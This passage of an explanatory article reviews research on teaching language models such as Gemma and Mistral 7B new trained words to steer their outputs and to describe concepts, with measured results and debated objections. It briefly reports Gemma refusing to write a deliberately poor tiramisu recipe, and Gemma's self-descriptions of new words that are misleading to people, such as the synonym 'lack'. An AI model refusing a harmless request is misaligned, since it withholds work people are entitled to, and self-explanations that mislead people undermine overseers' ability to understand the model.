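The researchers also proposed a way to add such a word to a language model. The new word gets its own embedding, and training adjusts only that embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses to requests that contain the word. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

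Two of their three small experiments taught Google's model Gemma new words for human concepts, response length and variety. The third tried to capture a concept of Gemma's own. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and rated them, and the new word came to stand for whatever distinguished the responses it rated highest. When the researchers asked for an "extremely" good response in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to provide one. A person could learn from this that Gemma gives its own refusals low ratings. But the difference in ratings is small, and the experiments had no human participants.

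### Asking the model what a word means

Later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can often describe its new words, although it has never seen definitions of them. When asked about a word that stood for wrong answers, a newer Gemma model referred to "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

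Such a description could be invented, so the researchers replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the model behaved in the same way. They measured how much of the distance between ordinary responses and the training examples this covered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}} .$$

Across seven simple concepts, the new words covered 92 per cent of the distance on average. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, covered 83 per cent. The best of Gemma's single-word synonyms covered 39 per cent.

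A description that works on a machine may still mislead people. For a word that stood for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack", which makes little sense in English. Yet when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The longer descriptions can be inaccurate too. The one for wrong answers covered 127 per cent of the distance, so it produced answers that were worse than the training examples. It was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, but a wrong answer can also be a fluent sentence.

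The researchers also trained a word for responses that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference response, a concept that people don't normally have. Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when given a few examples instead. A person can use this word to get the responses without knowing what makes them probable. The scoring was done by software and measured only whether the word controlled Gemma's responses, not whether people understood the concept.

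### Are the existing words enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider four objections to their proposal. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts, making new words unnecessary. They reply that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as models surpass people. Larger vision models don't agree with human similarity judgments any better than smaller ones do, but this doesn't show that the gap is growing.

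Two other objections are that researchers should map every feature and circuit, and that they should try to explain the mechanism exactly, with as little abstraction as possible. The reply is that people can have a complete map and still not understand the system. Biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone doesn't explain how the worm's nervous system works. This is a good argument for some abstraction, but SAE features with ordinary descriptions are abstractions too.

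The remaining objection is that people can describe any concept with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think long descriptions would be too clumsy to use and combine.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) provide a partial test in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained two new words for the model Mistral 7B, one for answers of under 50 words and one for answers suitable for young children. They used the same measure of distance covered to compare these words with the ordinary instructions that had produced the training examples.

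| Request | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| One new word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

For short answers, ordinary English did about as well as the new word, and for children's answers it did clearly better. Combining the new words also worked badly, although they are supposed to be easy to combine. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, but their training data included examples of several concepts together.

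These results don't refute the proposal, because people already have words for "short" and "suitable for children", and the training examples came from instructions in English. New words should be most useful for concepts that nobody can yet describe, such as whatever connects AlphaZero's bishop detour with its quiet queen move. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of chess players the same examples of such a concept and giving only one group a new name for it. If the name helps, that group should find more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions.
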